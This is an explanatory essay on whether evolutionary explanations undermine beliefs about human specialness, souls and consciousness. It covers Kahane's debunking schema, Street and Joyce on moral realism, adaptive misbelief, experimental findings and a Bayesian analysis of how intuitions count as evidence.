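# Evolutionary explanations of humans' sense of being special, and whether they undermine beliefs about consciousness

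## What are the beliefs at issue, and what does it mean to debunk one?

Many people believe that humans matter more than other animals, that a living or thinking thing contains something a stone lacks, and that conscious experience is real and more than the workings of a brain. These beliefs make up the human sense of being special, the sense that humans, living things or conscious minds have a worth or nature that sets them apart from the rest of the world. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed evolutionary explanations for several of these beliefs. Some thinkers go further and argue that if natural selection would have produced the beliefs whether or not they were true, nobody has good reason to hold them. A debunking argument claims that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it, and an evolutionary debunking argument is one in which that origin is natural selection.

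Natural selection spreads inherited traits that help individuals survive and reproduce, over many generations. These traits include features of the brain and tendencies to believe one thing rather than another. True beliefs usually help an animal, but a tendency spreads because of its effect on reproduction, and a tendency toward less accurate beliefs sometimes leads to more offspring. Lim (2016), in *Cognitive Science of Religion and Folk Theistic Belief*, gives a standard example. An animal that flees from a rustle in the grass when nothing is there wastes a little energy, while an animal that ignores a real predator may die, so selection can favor a detector that sees predators too often over a more accurate one.

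### Worth, make-up and consciousness

People believe that humans are worth much more than other animals. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) reviews several experiments on this belief. In one, adults chose between saving one human and some number of dogs, and 61% saved the human even over 100 dogs. When the animals were pigs, more than 77% did. In another, 140 people divided $100 between a charity for humans and a charity for animals, described as equally effective at reducing suffering. They gave the human charity $68 on average.

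Few people think animals count for nothing. The same researchers asked 603 Americans whether it was right to kill or destroy ten things of one kind to save a hundred of the same kind. On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant more clearly right, the mean was 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for animals and 5.83 for objects such as paintings and chairs. The dilemmas were imaginary, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight, but their order suggests that most people think animals matter somewhat and humans matter a great deal more. A critic of that belief has to show that the gap is too wide, which is harder than showing that animals matter at all.

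Beliefs about make-up concern what humans or living things contain. The most common is belief in a soul. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religious and spiritual beliefs*, found that 86% of US adults, including a third of atheists, think humans have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. In the same survey, 80% accepted that humans have evolved, 47% with God guiding or allowing the process and 33% without. At least 66% must therefore hold both beliefs, so accepting evolution does not by itself stop people believing in a soul.

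Not everyone reserves the extra ingredient for humans, either. According to Pew Research Center's *Spiritual beliefs*, 57% of US adults think that other animals can have spirits or spiritual energies, 48% think the same of parts of nature such as mountains and trees, and 26% of objects such as crystals. Many evangelical Protestants, by contrast, appear to think that only humans have spirits. "Spiritual energies" is a looser phrase than "soul", which probably inflates the figures for trees and crystals. Both surveys cover only the United States.

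The beliefs about consciousness include the claims that conscious experience exists, that it is not physical, and that some beings have it while others, such as robots or rocks, do not. A person can accept one of these and reject another. There is less evidence about how many people hold these beliefs than there is for beliefs about souls or animals. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, observes that experimenters have mostly studied which beings people credit with feelings, or whether people think a self could survive the death of its body. They have done much less research on whether ordinary people find consciousness itself hard to explain in physical terms, though one study he cites found that people judge subjective experience relatively hard for science to explain. Chalmers assumes that such intuitions are widespread, or at least have a widely shared basis, but acknowledges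 that evidence could overturn this assumption.

### The problem of consciousness and the main positions on it

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. On the usual definition, which Chalmers adopts, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, from its own point of view. Seeing a bright red square and being in pain are conscious states. Someone's belief that Paris is in France is not a conscious state, at least while they are thinking about something else.

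To explain how people learn, remember or describe their sensations, scientists look for the neural or computational mechanisms responsible. Chalmers calls such questions the easy problems, meaning that researchers know in principle what a solution would look like. The hard problem is to explain why felt experience accompanies any of this functioning. A full account of how someone jerks back a burnt hand, cries out and avoids the stove next time would still seem to leave open why the burn hurts.

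People's puzzlement about this is itself a fact about human behaviour, and brain science can look for its causes. Chalmers uses the name problem intuitions for the dispositions behind it, and he sorts the central ones into four kinds:

- explanatory intuitions, such as that no account of brain function would explain experience;
- metaphysical intuitions, such as that consciousness is not physical;
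- intuitions about knowledge, such as that nobody but a bat can know what it is like to be one;
- intuitions about possibility, such as that a perfect physical copy of a person might feel nothing.

Two closely related intuitions are that robots lack consciousness and that consciousness makes life worth living. The second gives anyone who holds it a reason to rank conscious beings above everything else.

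The meta-problem is to explain the problem intuitions without assuming that consciousness exists. Strictly speaking, it is one of the easy problems, because it concerns what people are disposed to say and judge. A complete solution would include an evolutionary history of how brains came to generate these intuitions and what use, if any, the intuitions were to the people who had them.

Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness exists and, separately, about whether it is physical. Realists hold that it exists. Physicalists hold that everything is physical, including minds, while dualists hold that some mental states are neither physical nor reducible to the physical. A realist can be a physicalist or a dualist. A physicalist realist may say that pain is a process in the brain, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. In a survey of professional philosophers published in 2014 and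 cited by Chalmers, 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% endorsed non-physicalism.

Illusionists hold that consciousness is not as it seems. Weak illusionists accept that it exists but deny that it has some feature it appears to have, such as being non-physical, so they still count as realists. Strong illusionists deny that it exists. Balog, an opponent, describes the strong view in *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) as the claim that there is nothing it is like to feel sad or to smell lavender. Many philosophers think this is so obviously false that they would reject it despite strong arguments. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) disputes this confidence. Chalmers, a realist, thinks that only the strong version would make the hard problem go away, because the problem arises from the fact that there is something it is like to be us, and it remains whether that something is physical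 or not.

### Two premises and a virus

Several later writers have borrowed the form that Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gave to debunking arguments. Let S be a person, p the claim S believes, and X some process:

1. X explains S's belief that p (the causal premise).
2. X is an off-track process (the epistemic premise).
3. Therefore S's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process is a way of forming beliefs that would yield the same belief whether or not that belief were true. Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is one. Most are less random, such as Kahane's example of a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much.

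*When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, by Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, describes a case in which you believe that exposure to sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learn that you have a virus that causes its hosts to believe exactly this. The causal premise is that the virus explains your belief. The epistemic premise is that the virus would have given you the same belief even if sunlight were harmless. Your belief is therefore no evidence that sunlight is dangerous, and you should give it up.

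Philosophers disagree about whether people are justified in holding a belief before they learn that it has a bad origin. On some theories of justification, a bad origin does no harm as long as the believer doesn't know about it. Kahane argues that the theories converge once the believer finds out, because on any plausible view it is then unjustified to keep the belief. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, concludes that a debunker need not claim that everyone in history held the belief without justification, since the argument can be limited to people who have heard it.

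For a debunking argument to work, its causal premise must establish that the off-track process leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth. An off-track cause alone is not enough, because every belief has some in its past. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics and so might never have believed the theory of relativity, but this does nothing to discredit his belief. Suppose the virus only makes its host nervous about the sun, and the host reads the medical literature on skin cancer and finds good evidence there. The argument then fails, because the evidence now sustains the belief. If the virus also warps the host's reading, so that every study looks like confirmation, the argument succeeds.

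An evolutionary debunking argument replaces the virus with natural selection, or evolution more broadly. Kahane notes that the belief need not have been useful to anyone's ancestors. If the disposition behind it spread by chance, or as a by-product of something else, its origin is even more like a coin flip. No particular evolutionary story has to be right, as long as some such story probably is. But the debunker does have to claim that people are born with a strong push towards the belief, and Kahane thinks the stories philosophers had told by 2011 fell far short of the empirical detail needed.

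The epistemic premise needs a separate defense for each subject. Like most writers, Kahane assumes that evolution made perception broadly reliable, so an evolutionary origin alone does not put a belief off track. The premise also presupposes that there is a truth for the belief to miss. This is trivial for beliefs about sunlight but much less so for beliefs about human worth, because someone who thinks that our own concerns are the source of all value can deny that there was ever an independent fact for evolution to track.

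Ordinary people seem to accept the schema but resist its evolutionary use. In their first experiment, Plunkett and colleagues had 173 adults read about Michael, who learns that a certain region of his brain was active when he expressed a belief, for example that there is a God. Some participants read that activity in this region usually goes with true beliefs, some that it goes with false ones, and some only that it goes with beliefs on that sort of topic. Participants thought the link with truth should make Michael more confident and the link with falsehood less confident, roughly as the schema implies. But they also took the neutral explanation as grounds for more confidence. In later experiments, people also treated the fact that a brain mechanism was working normally, as it had evolved to, as support for the belief it produced. An evolutionary debunker has to deny this, since a debunker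 holds that a mechanism can do exactly what it evolved to do and still be off track. The experiments do not settle who is right, but they indicate that the evolutionary version of the epistemic premise conflicts with a common way of thinking, so a debunker cannot take it for granted.

### Undercutting a belief and rebutting it

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater, meaning new information that can oblige someone to withdraw a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. For example, someone who infers that all swans are white after seeing only white ones meets a rebutting defeater on first seeing a black swan. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a conclusion without being evidence against it. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom you trust, then tells you that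 Herbert is incompetent. You still believe that Herbert made the claim, but his word no longer gives you a reason to think it true. You have gained no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

The diagnosis in the sunlight case undercuts the belief, meaning that it weakens the grounds for holding it without showing that it is false. A large, careful trial in which people who spent time in the sun fared no worse than others would rebut the belief by providing evidence that it is false. Debunking arguments supply undercutting defeaters, which Kahane calls undermining defeaters.

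On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it survives, so a host who also has sound medical evidence can keep the belief after the diagnosis. A debunker must therefore deal with every ground a person has, and some people who believe in souls rely on scripture or testimony as well as on intuition. Pollock's account also allows that a defeater can itself be defeated. If Simon turns out to be a liar, Herbert's word counts again, and if the blood test was wrong, the host can rely on his original grounds again. In the same way, anyone who learns that an evolutionary explanation of their belief is mistaken regains whatever support the belief had before.

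### Why the genetic fallacy is not a sufficient reply

A familiar objection to any debunking argument is that judging a claim false because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, describes the traditional diagnosis that people commit this fallacy when they confuse the context in which someone arrives at a belief with the context in which someone justifies it. Kahane gives the example of a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, a critic would still have to find something wrong with Marx's reasons. According to *Problems for Moral Debunkers*, arguments of the form "You just believe that because..." were long dismissed on these grounds, although analytic philosophers have lately revived them.

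The objection fails against Kahane's schema because the schema's conclusion is about whether a belief is justified. Lim stresses that nothing in the argument makes a belief's origin bear on whether it is true. Learning about the virus has no bearing on whether sunlight is dangerous, but it can take away the host's only reason for thinking so. Marx published his reasons, and a reader can assess them without knowing about his skin condition. The origin of a belief matters most when people have no further reasons to give and can only report how things seem to them. Kahane thinks disputes about value often reach that point. Disputes about consciousness arguably reach it sooner, since most people, if asked why they believe they are conscious, could say little more than that it seems so.

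Some philosophers would concede less to the debunker. Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude undermines only the argument that the attitude must be justified because everybody has it, and leaves open whether it is justified. Kahane finds this too weak, because if only intuition ever supported the attitude, and the explanation has discredited that intuition, nobody has a reason left to think the attitude justified.

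Debunkers commit the fallacy when they move from "unjustified" to "false". On Kahane's account, debunking a belief can at most improve the standing of its denial by comparison. The denial may have a suspect origin too. If an evolved disposition explains why many people find dualism compelling, some other bias might explain why others find it absurd. Korman therefore treats debunking as a supplement to arguments that a thing does not exist, useful because it removes intuitions that count against them. Strong illusionists likewise need such arguments as well as debunking. Chalmers, who sets out a debunking argument about consciousness in order to answer it, distinguishes the argument's conclusion from illusionism, which he calls a natural consequence of that conclusion.

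How far debunking can undermine the sense of being special therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the evolutionary explanations are true. The causal premise depends on them, and a plausible story about human ancestors is not yet evidence. The second is whether the explanations would undermine the beliefs if they were true, which depends on whether selection was off track about the subject and on what other grounds people have for the beliefs. The third is whether consciousness is a special case. A person who doubts the virus-borne belief can set it aside and study the effects of sunlight, but nobody can set their own experience aside to check whether it exists. Philosophers disagree about whether this protects the belief in consciousness or merely makes it hard to give up.

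## When does natural selection produce false beliefs?

Natural selection acts on a belief only through the behavior it leads to. If an animal believes a predator is near, that belief can help it survive and have young only by making it do something useful, such as run. A tendency to form true beliefs about a subject therefore spreads only where they lead to more useful behavior than false ones, and by enough to make up for the time and energy needed to form them.

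How much an animal benefits from having true beliefs depends greatly on the subject, as Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. An animal clearly benefits from knowing that a fire is raging in front of it or that a predator is charging. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and selection would tend to remove a detector because it takes energy to build and run. Other beliefs help those who hold them whether or not they are true. A parent who judges that she ought to care for her children will tend to care for them, and so leave more descendants. She would leave just as many if there were no fact about what parents ought to do.

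### Two arguments about morality

Street and another philosopher, Richard Joyce, each turned this observation into a debunking argument about morality, and later debunkers have modeled their arguments on these two. Street argues against value realism, the view that some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after long reflection.

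Her first premise is that natural selection has heavily shaped those attitudes. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that being helped is a reason to help in return. Hardly anyone makes the opposite judgments, such as that you should harm whoever treats you well, though they are just as easy to state. Street thinks people inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than whole moral judgments, and that culture and reflection then work on these tendencies. She expects that our considered morality would be different if we had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own. She calls this account speculative and makes her argument conditional on it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses that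 both she and Joyce rely on, so the causal premise is open to dispute even in the best-known cases.

Value realists then face a dilemma over whether the pressures that shaped our attitudes were related to the independent truths about value. If they weren't, Street says, forming moral beliefs has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

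One objection to this argument is that people can reflect on their moral feelings and reject some of them. Street replies that reflection on values always tests some evaluative judgments against others, so if selection has distorted all of them, reflection relies on distorted judgments too. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (Noah McKay, 2023) defends this reply against William FitzPatrick, who holds that a morally competent person can grasp why a cruel practice, for example, is wrong, and that its wrongness explains the person's belief. McKay asks where the person got a first notion of what makes actions wrong, if not from evolved feeling. He compares the person to a scientist who tries to correct his assistants' inaccurate data just by thinking hard. The scientist could still learn something by drawing on other knowledge, so McKay's argument depends on there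 being no such independent source of knowledge in ethics.

The realist can instead say that selection did respond to the truths about value. On this tracking account, ancestors who grasped what they had reason to do fared better, much as faster cheetahs did. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. According to the rival, evaluative judgments spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses, as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away. This account does not require any independent moral truths, and it makes clear how the judgments helped. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist can hardly explain that tendency by saying that outsiders matter less.

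One of Street's examples is the judgment that killing a human is much more serious than killing an animal or a plant. On the tracking account, the only available explanation is that people think so because it is true. On the adaptive link account, ancestors who judged and acted this way left more descendants. Street concludes that we should give up value realism, but she does not ask anyone to give up their values. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, there are no independent truths about value that selection could have led us away from.

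Joyce draws a more destructive conclusion. Harvard University's *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on his work, lays out the steps. In his account, our ancestors first came to help relatives. Selection favors such help when *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* the cost to the helper and *r* how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so selection favors help when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Our ancestors later came to help non-relatives who would return the favor. A mere desire to help would not have been a dependable motive, because tiredness, distraction or a stronger desire can override it. Joyce thinks selection instead gave people a disposition to believe they are *required* to help.

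According to the handout, this story alone doesn't show that we make moral judgments irrespective of their truth, because the same reasoning would apply to arithmetic, which presumably also evolved for its usefulness. Joyce needs a further premise, that moral judgments would have improved our ancestors' reproductive success even if they had been untrue. A similar premise about arithmetic is implausible, because a mother of five who counts four children as five will leave one behind.

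Given the further premise, Joyce compares us to John, who is neurotically paranoid about Sally and would think she was out to get him whatever she did. Once we learn this, John's conviction gives us no reason to think that Sally means him harm. Joyce also argues that our moral beliefs are probably false, but this requires independent evidence that moral demands are unlikely to exist, just as we would need independent evidence to conclude that John is wrong about Sally.

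### The Milvian bridge

Street and Joyce leave open the general question of how to tell which beliefs evolution supports and which it doesn't. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths propose a test named after the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312 AD. According to tradition, Constantine won the battle because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false. A "Milvian bridge" is a similar link between the truth of beliefs and evolutionary success. For a given subject, the facts must be related to the success of beliefs about them in a way that makes it reasonable to accept and act on the beliefs our evolved faculties produce. The test allows for some error, since no animal has only true beliefs.

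Natural selection tends to make perception accurate. Koon (2021) observes in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that, on any plausible account, vision evolved because it captures information about the color, shape and distance of things, which helps an animal find food and avoid danger. The truth of visual beliefs is therefore part of the explanation of why vision exists. Wilkins and Griffiths extend this conclusion to all the commonsense beliefs that guide everyday action, such as that one has a body and that other bodies are arranged around it in space.

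The evolutionary case for trusting science is less direct, because being right about quantum mechanics did not help our ancestors reproduce. But scientists defend their methods with data and arguments that people can check using ordinary faculties. If those faculties are trustworthy, people can also use them to find where the faculties go wrong, as they do when they discover a perceptual illusion.

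If moral truths are independent of us, natural selection gives us no reason to expect our moral beliefs to be true, because no current evolutionary account of the moral sense mentions any advantage from detecting such truths. Charles Darwin had seen the difficulty, writing that if humans lived as hive bees do, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Wilkins and Griffiths allow that a defender of morality can avoid this problem by denying that moral truths must match some external state of affairs, which is close to Street's own solution.

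Wilkins and Griffiths think religious belief fails the test and has no such escape. On one evolutionary account, belief in God spread because professing it was a hard-to-fake signal of loyalty to one's community. On another, an overactive mechanism for detecting agents leads people to see someone behind natural events. The existence of a god plays no part in either explanation. Some liberal theologians have tried to remove the supernatural claims from religion, but few believers will follow them, so religious belief still makes claims about the world that could be false. The conclusion depends on these evolutionary accounts, which are much less certain than the account of vision. As Wilkins and Griffiths stress, it also doesn't apply to anyone who has independent reasons for their faith.

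### How a false belief can pay

If a belief fails the test, its truth played no part in its success. In some cases, falsehood itself seems to have helped. Suppose the animal that flees from a rustle in the grass uses one unit of energy on each needless flight, and that failing to flee from a real predator harms it as much as losing a hundred units. Fleeing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a hundred. For rustles only just above that threshold, fleeing is still the best choice, even though about 99 alarms in 100 will be false.

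When people decide under uncertainty, they can make fewer mistakes of one kind, such as seeing a predator that isn't there, only by making more of the opposite kind, such as missing one that is. Natural selection therefore favors a bias toward the mistake that does less harm to survival and reproduction, an idea psychologists call error management.

Wilkins and Griffiths deny that this shows selection working against truth. On their definition, animals track truth optimally if they get "as much relevant truth as they can afford" and tolerate no more error than they must. A jumpy predator detector meets that standard, and it would be useless if there were no predators. This seems right about the detector as a whole, but a debunker usually cares about one kind of output. If nearly all the alarms set off by a certain kind of rustle are false, those alarms are poor evidence of a predator, however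 well designed the detector is. Wilkins and Griffiths accept this point when they discuss religion, since on the agent-detection account they class belief in hidden agents as the false alarms of a useful system.

The jumpy animal also may not believe anything false. A hiker who leaps back from a curved stick may think only that it isn't worth waiting to find out whether it's a snake. Partly for this reason, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett set strict criteria in *The Evolution of Misbelief* for what they call adaptive misbelief. The false belief must have helped our ancestors systematically, not by occasional luck. It must be a real belief, not just a cautious policy for action. And the belief itself must have been useful, rather than merely a by-product of a useful but biased system.

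They illustrate the last condition with the car mirror that makes things look farther away than they are. The driver benefits from the wider field of view, and the distortion is only a side effect, so the mirror is not a model of adaptive misbelief. An alarm clock that secretly set itself ten minutes fast each night would be a closer model, though the trick would stop working once the owner noticed it.

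Of the candidates they survey, McKay and Dennett conclude that only positive illusions, the unrealistically favorable views people have of themselves and their prospects, qualify. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that useful false beliefs are common but that the case for positive illusions is weak, while *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010) questions whether even positive illusions meet the criteria. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett tried to find a position between these two views.

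Overrating one's own abilities is one way of feeling special, but it is very different from believing in souls or in the superiority of the human species, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Debunkers also do not need to establish that adaptive misbeliefs exist, since a belief can fail to track the truth without its falsehood ever having been useful. Adaptive misbelief is only the most striking way evolution can lead people to false beliefs.

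### Does the argument discredit science too?

If a belief could be discredited just by saying that natural selection favors reproduction and not truth, then so could every other belief, including the belief in evolution that this argument relies on. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses this point against people who believe in evolution without a creator. He argues that if natural selection alone produced the human mind, we have no reason to suppose that any of our beliefs are true.

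Wilkins and Griffiths reply that "for fitness, not for truth" is a false contrast. Some frogs signal by waving a hind leg, and biologists can ask whether selection favored the wave because it is silent or because other frogs can see it beside a noisy stream. It would make no sense to ask whether selection favored the wave for its visibility or for its fitness benefit, since being visible is how it enhances fitness. Similarly, tracking truth is one way to reproduce successfully, like foraging well or breathing efficiently.

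The main question about any mental faculty is what function it served. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so it must have done something valuable. Wilkins and Griffiths cannot see what basic function cognition could have other than getting things right. True beliefs explain why an animal's actions succeed across many situations, because the world is then as the animal takes it to be. Moral judgment, however, could plausibly have had a function other than getting things right, which Street describes as linking circumstances to responses and Koon as promoting cooperation.

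This defense is partly circular because it uses evolutionary biology to vindicate the faculties people used to discover evolutionary biology. Koon answers that the circularity would matter only if we had to prove a faculty reliable before trusting it. Nobody can do that for the senses taken together. He proposes a weaker condition, that people lose their justification when the balance of independent evidence suggests that a faculty is *un*reliable. Nothing we know about the evolution of vision suggests that. Plantinga would say that evolution without a creator does suggest it, so Koon's answer depends on the case that perception helps us survive and reproduce by being accurate. That case is strong for beliefs about cliffs and predators, and weaker for beliefs about things further removed from them.

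One version of the overreach objection is harder to dismiss. Harvard University's *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), another handout, reports the common response to Street that if her argument refutes realism about what we have reason to do, it also refutes realism about what we have reason to believe. Many philosophers find the second result absurd, because it would make what counts as good evidence depend on our attitudes. It is also awkward for debunkers, because calling a belief unjustified is a claim about what people ought to believe.

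### The narrower principle

The principle that survives requires more than an evolved origin. Koon's version applies when we have good reason to think that a belief-forming mechanism evolved mainly to do something other than produce true beliefs about a subject. If the truth about that subject is independent of us, and no other faculty with a sounder history can confirm the beliefs the mechanism produces, then we have reason to think the mechanism is unreliable on that subject.

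Koon motivates this with an invented species, the Transarcturians, who feel strongly that certain regions of their planet are forbidden. They cannot say why, and their philosophers argue over whether they should minimize the total time anyone spends there or treat staying out as a duty to be weighed against other duties. Visiting scientists conclude that the regions once held radioactive thorium, which damaged eggs and sperm, and that natural selection gave the inhabitants an inborn aversion to entering. The thorium decayed to lead long ago. It seems that the Transarcturians should stop trusting their sense of the forbidden when they learn this, even though nobody has shown them that entering the regions is permitted.

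It matters whether a belief can be confirmed. Reading is too recent for selection to have shaped it much, so the ability probably came as a by-product of faculties for speech. Reading is reliable even though selection did not produce it for the sake of truth, and we can easily check this by writing a message, handing it to a friend and listening to what they read out. Koon thinks foundational moral beliefs allow no such check, because no observation could confirm or refute them.

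The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that we can't tell whether our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken without assuming something about what morality is like. Koon answers with the story of Pete, who is given a clicking box and told that it detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete then learns that its makers built it as a metronome and threw it out as defective. He should stop believing that the box detects the fields, even though he has no idea what they are or whether they exist. Koon argues that something selected or designed for one task usually fails at an arbitrary other one. The heart, for example, pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic. A moral realist can accept this as a rule of thumb and still deny that tracking moral truth is an arbitrary other task for a faculty that evolved to make people cooperate.

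Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, doubts that anything follows from the mere fact that the truth of moral beliefs played no part in their selection, because evolution explains only part of how a person came to a belief, and events within their own lifetime explain the rest. He thinks debunkers should instead appeal to accidents of ancestry. Whales, for example, have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, while fish have vertical tails, and neither orientation is the correct one. If our moral outlook reflects similar accidents, we have a different reason to doubt it, which is that a slightly different history would have left us just as confident of something else.

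### When one fact explains both the belief and its truth

Realists can accept the whole evolutionary story and reply that some third factor may connect evolved beliefs to the truth. A falling barometer and a coming storm are connected in this way. Neither causes the other, but low air pressure explains both, so the barometer is a good guide to the storm. Harvard University's handout on Joyce traces a version of this third-factor reply to Robert Nozick, in which the features of moral behavior that made it useful to our ancestors are the same features that make it right. If so, Joyce's premise that moral judgments would have been useful even if untrue is mistaken.

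Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the third factor, including survival, well-being, consciousness and pain. For example, selection led people to believe that survival is good, because those who valued it tended to survive. If survival is good, that belief is true, and the match is not a coincidence. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) first supposes that a certain normative claim is true, then that it is false. He argues that realists can accept one horn of Street's dilemma in the first case and the other horn in the second, so the dilemma poses no new problem for them.

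Koon objects that the reply relies on moral intuition, the faculty whose reliability is in question. He imagines that a colleague has put a drug in Alex's coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. Driving home, Alex sees three geese in a field and reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because the geese are there. This is a bad argument even if the geese are real, because Alex can't rely on what he sees of geese to judge whether his eyes are working. Koon argues that a realist who says survival is good reasons in the same way, since she knows this only through moral intuition.

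The main question is whether people judging a suspect faculty's reliability must set aside the beliefs it produces. Koon acknowledges that this is the least secure part of his argument, since some philosophers hold that a person should weigh all their evidence together, including the beliefs in question. The barometer example suggests a middle position. Sailors could compare the barometer's readings with the storms that followed, so they had independent evidence that the two were linked. A third-factor reply is strong when someone can establish the link in this way. Without an independent check, the reply shows only that the belief could be reliable. That is enough to refute a debunker who says it could not be, though a believer would want more.

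### Do people accept that a healthy mind can be off track?

This all assumes that a mechanism can work exactly as it evolved to and still mislead. Plunkett and colleagues found, in five experiments with American adults recruited online, that most people seem inclined to think otherwise. In the first four, participants judged how a fictional character, Michael, should revise a belief after learning something about the process associated with it, on a scale from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more confident). The first three experiments used six claims about science, religion and morality, such as "There is a God" and the claim that germs cause some diseases.

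In the first experiment, the mean was 1.36 when Michael's brain activity usually went with true beliefs, −0.40 when it usually went with false ones, and 0.83 in the neutral group, who read only that it went with beliefs on that topic. The one exception was that participants did not think Michael should lose confidence in a moral belief, even when it came with activity that signals error.

The researchers suspected that the neutral group had assumed the brain region was working normally. In the second experiment, they told each of 107 people either that it was working normally or that it was working abnormally, and told all of them that its activity had no connection with whether the belief was true. The people told it was working normally still had a mean of 0.75, while those told it was working abnormally had a mean of −0.06, indistinguishable from no change.

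The third experiment, with 258 people, extended this to explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and child development as well as neuroscience. The effect was smaller, at 0.34 for normal processes and −0.17 for abnormal ones, and again only the effect for normal processes differed reliably from zero. Participants also said that their own belief would be strengthened by learning that a normal process produced it, or that an abnormal process produced the opposite belief.

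The fourth experiment separated two meanings of "normal": common and working properly. The 196 participants read that a pattern of brain activity linked to belief in God was either common or uncommon, and that it came from either a brain system "doing what it evolved to do" or a defect. Whether the pattern was common made no difference. The mean was 0.39 when the pattern came from proper functioning and −0.45 when it came from a defect. The researchers excluded another 207 people, most of them for failing reading checks, but found the same effects when they included them.

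In the fifth experiment, 539 people considered a supposed discovery that explained either belief in God or atheism. They rated seven statements about it, such as that the finding was probably true and that schools should teach it. Atheists were more skeptical when the discovery attributed atheism to an abnormal process rather than a normal one, and the pattern reversed for belief in God. Among theists, the differences were too small to be reliable. So at least some people resist an explanation when they dislike what it implies about their beliefs.

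None of the experiments tested a full evolutionary debunking argument. Participants never read that a belief had spread because it was useful regardless of its truth, and they might respond differently if they did. Still, inferring that a mechanism is reliable because it works as it evolved to is sound only if it evolved partly to produce true beliefs about the subject.

McKay and Dennett give cases where a system produces a bad result without malfunctioning. A straight stick half under water looks bent to a person with perfect eyesight, because human vision never evolved to correct for the way water bends light. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is doing what immune systems have always done to foreign tissue. McKay and Dennett also describe a computer program that solves physics problems using Newton's laws. It gets the right answer for an apple falling from a tree. It runs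 just as smoothly for an apple approaching the speed of light, but gets the wrong answer because Newton's laws no longer hold at that speed.

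## Is an evolutionary explanation of an intuition evidence that it is false?

A true evolutionary explanation can leave an intuition with no weight as evidence without showing that the intuition is false. Some people who accept the explanation should still end up disbelieving what they used to believe. Whether they should depends mostly on how likely the claim was on other grounds. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability used to calculate how confident to be in a claim after learning something new, given how confident one was before.

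### How much an intuition counts for

People's intuition that humans have souls is evidence for that claim only to the extent that people would be more likely to have the intuition if the claim were true than if it were false.

The evidence here is the intuition, not people's belief in souls. Yeo points out in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* that people don't normally treat their believing something as further evidence for it, since that would count the same grounds twice. But they often reason from how a matter strikes them. An intuition can also survive disbelief, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

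Imagine 200 planets, each with an intelligent species like ours. Leaving intuitions aside, you have no more reason to think that a given species has souls than that it doesn't, so suppose that 100 of the species have them. The probability of H before you consider E, here 0.5, is the prior. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 species with souls have the intuition, and that only 10 of the 100 without souls do. Of the 100 species with the intuition, 90 therefore have souls. If all you know about your own species is that it has the intuition, you should be 90% confident that it has souls. This is the posterior, the probability of H once you have taken E into account. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

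P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

With these numbers, that is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. Yeo uses the same figures to illustrate a moral claim, and nobody has measured them for souls. The figure of 0.1 matters most, because using it means assuming that a species without souls would hardly ever feel that it had them.

An evolutionary debunker denies this. Suppose our ancestors survived by working out what other people were thinking, using brain systems that represent the mind as separate from the body. Those systems would produce the intuition whether or not anyone had a soul. In that case, 90 of the 100 species without souls also have the intuition, so only half of the 180 species with the intuition have souls. The posterior is therefore 0.5, the same as the prior.

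When the two likelihoods are equal, E leaves any prior unchanged. If someone's trust in scripture gave H a prior of 0.8, adding the intuition would have raised their confidence to about 0.97, and they should return to 0.8 on accepting the evolutionary account. Yeo concludes that a debunker can justifiably claim that people should lower their confidence, but not that their confidence must fall below a threshold such as one half.

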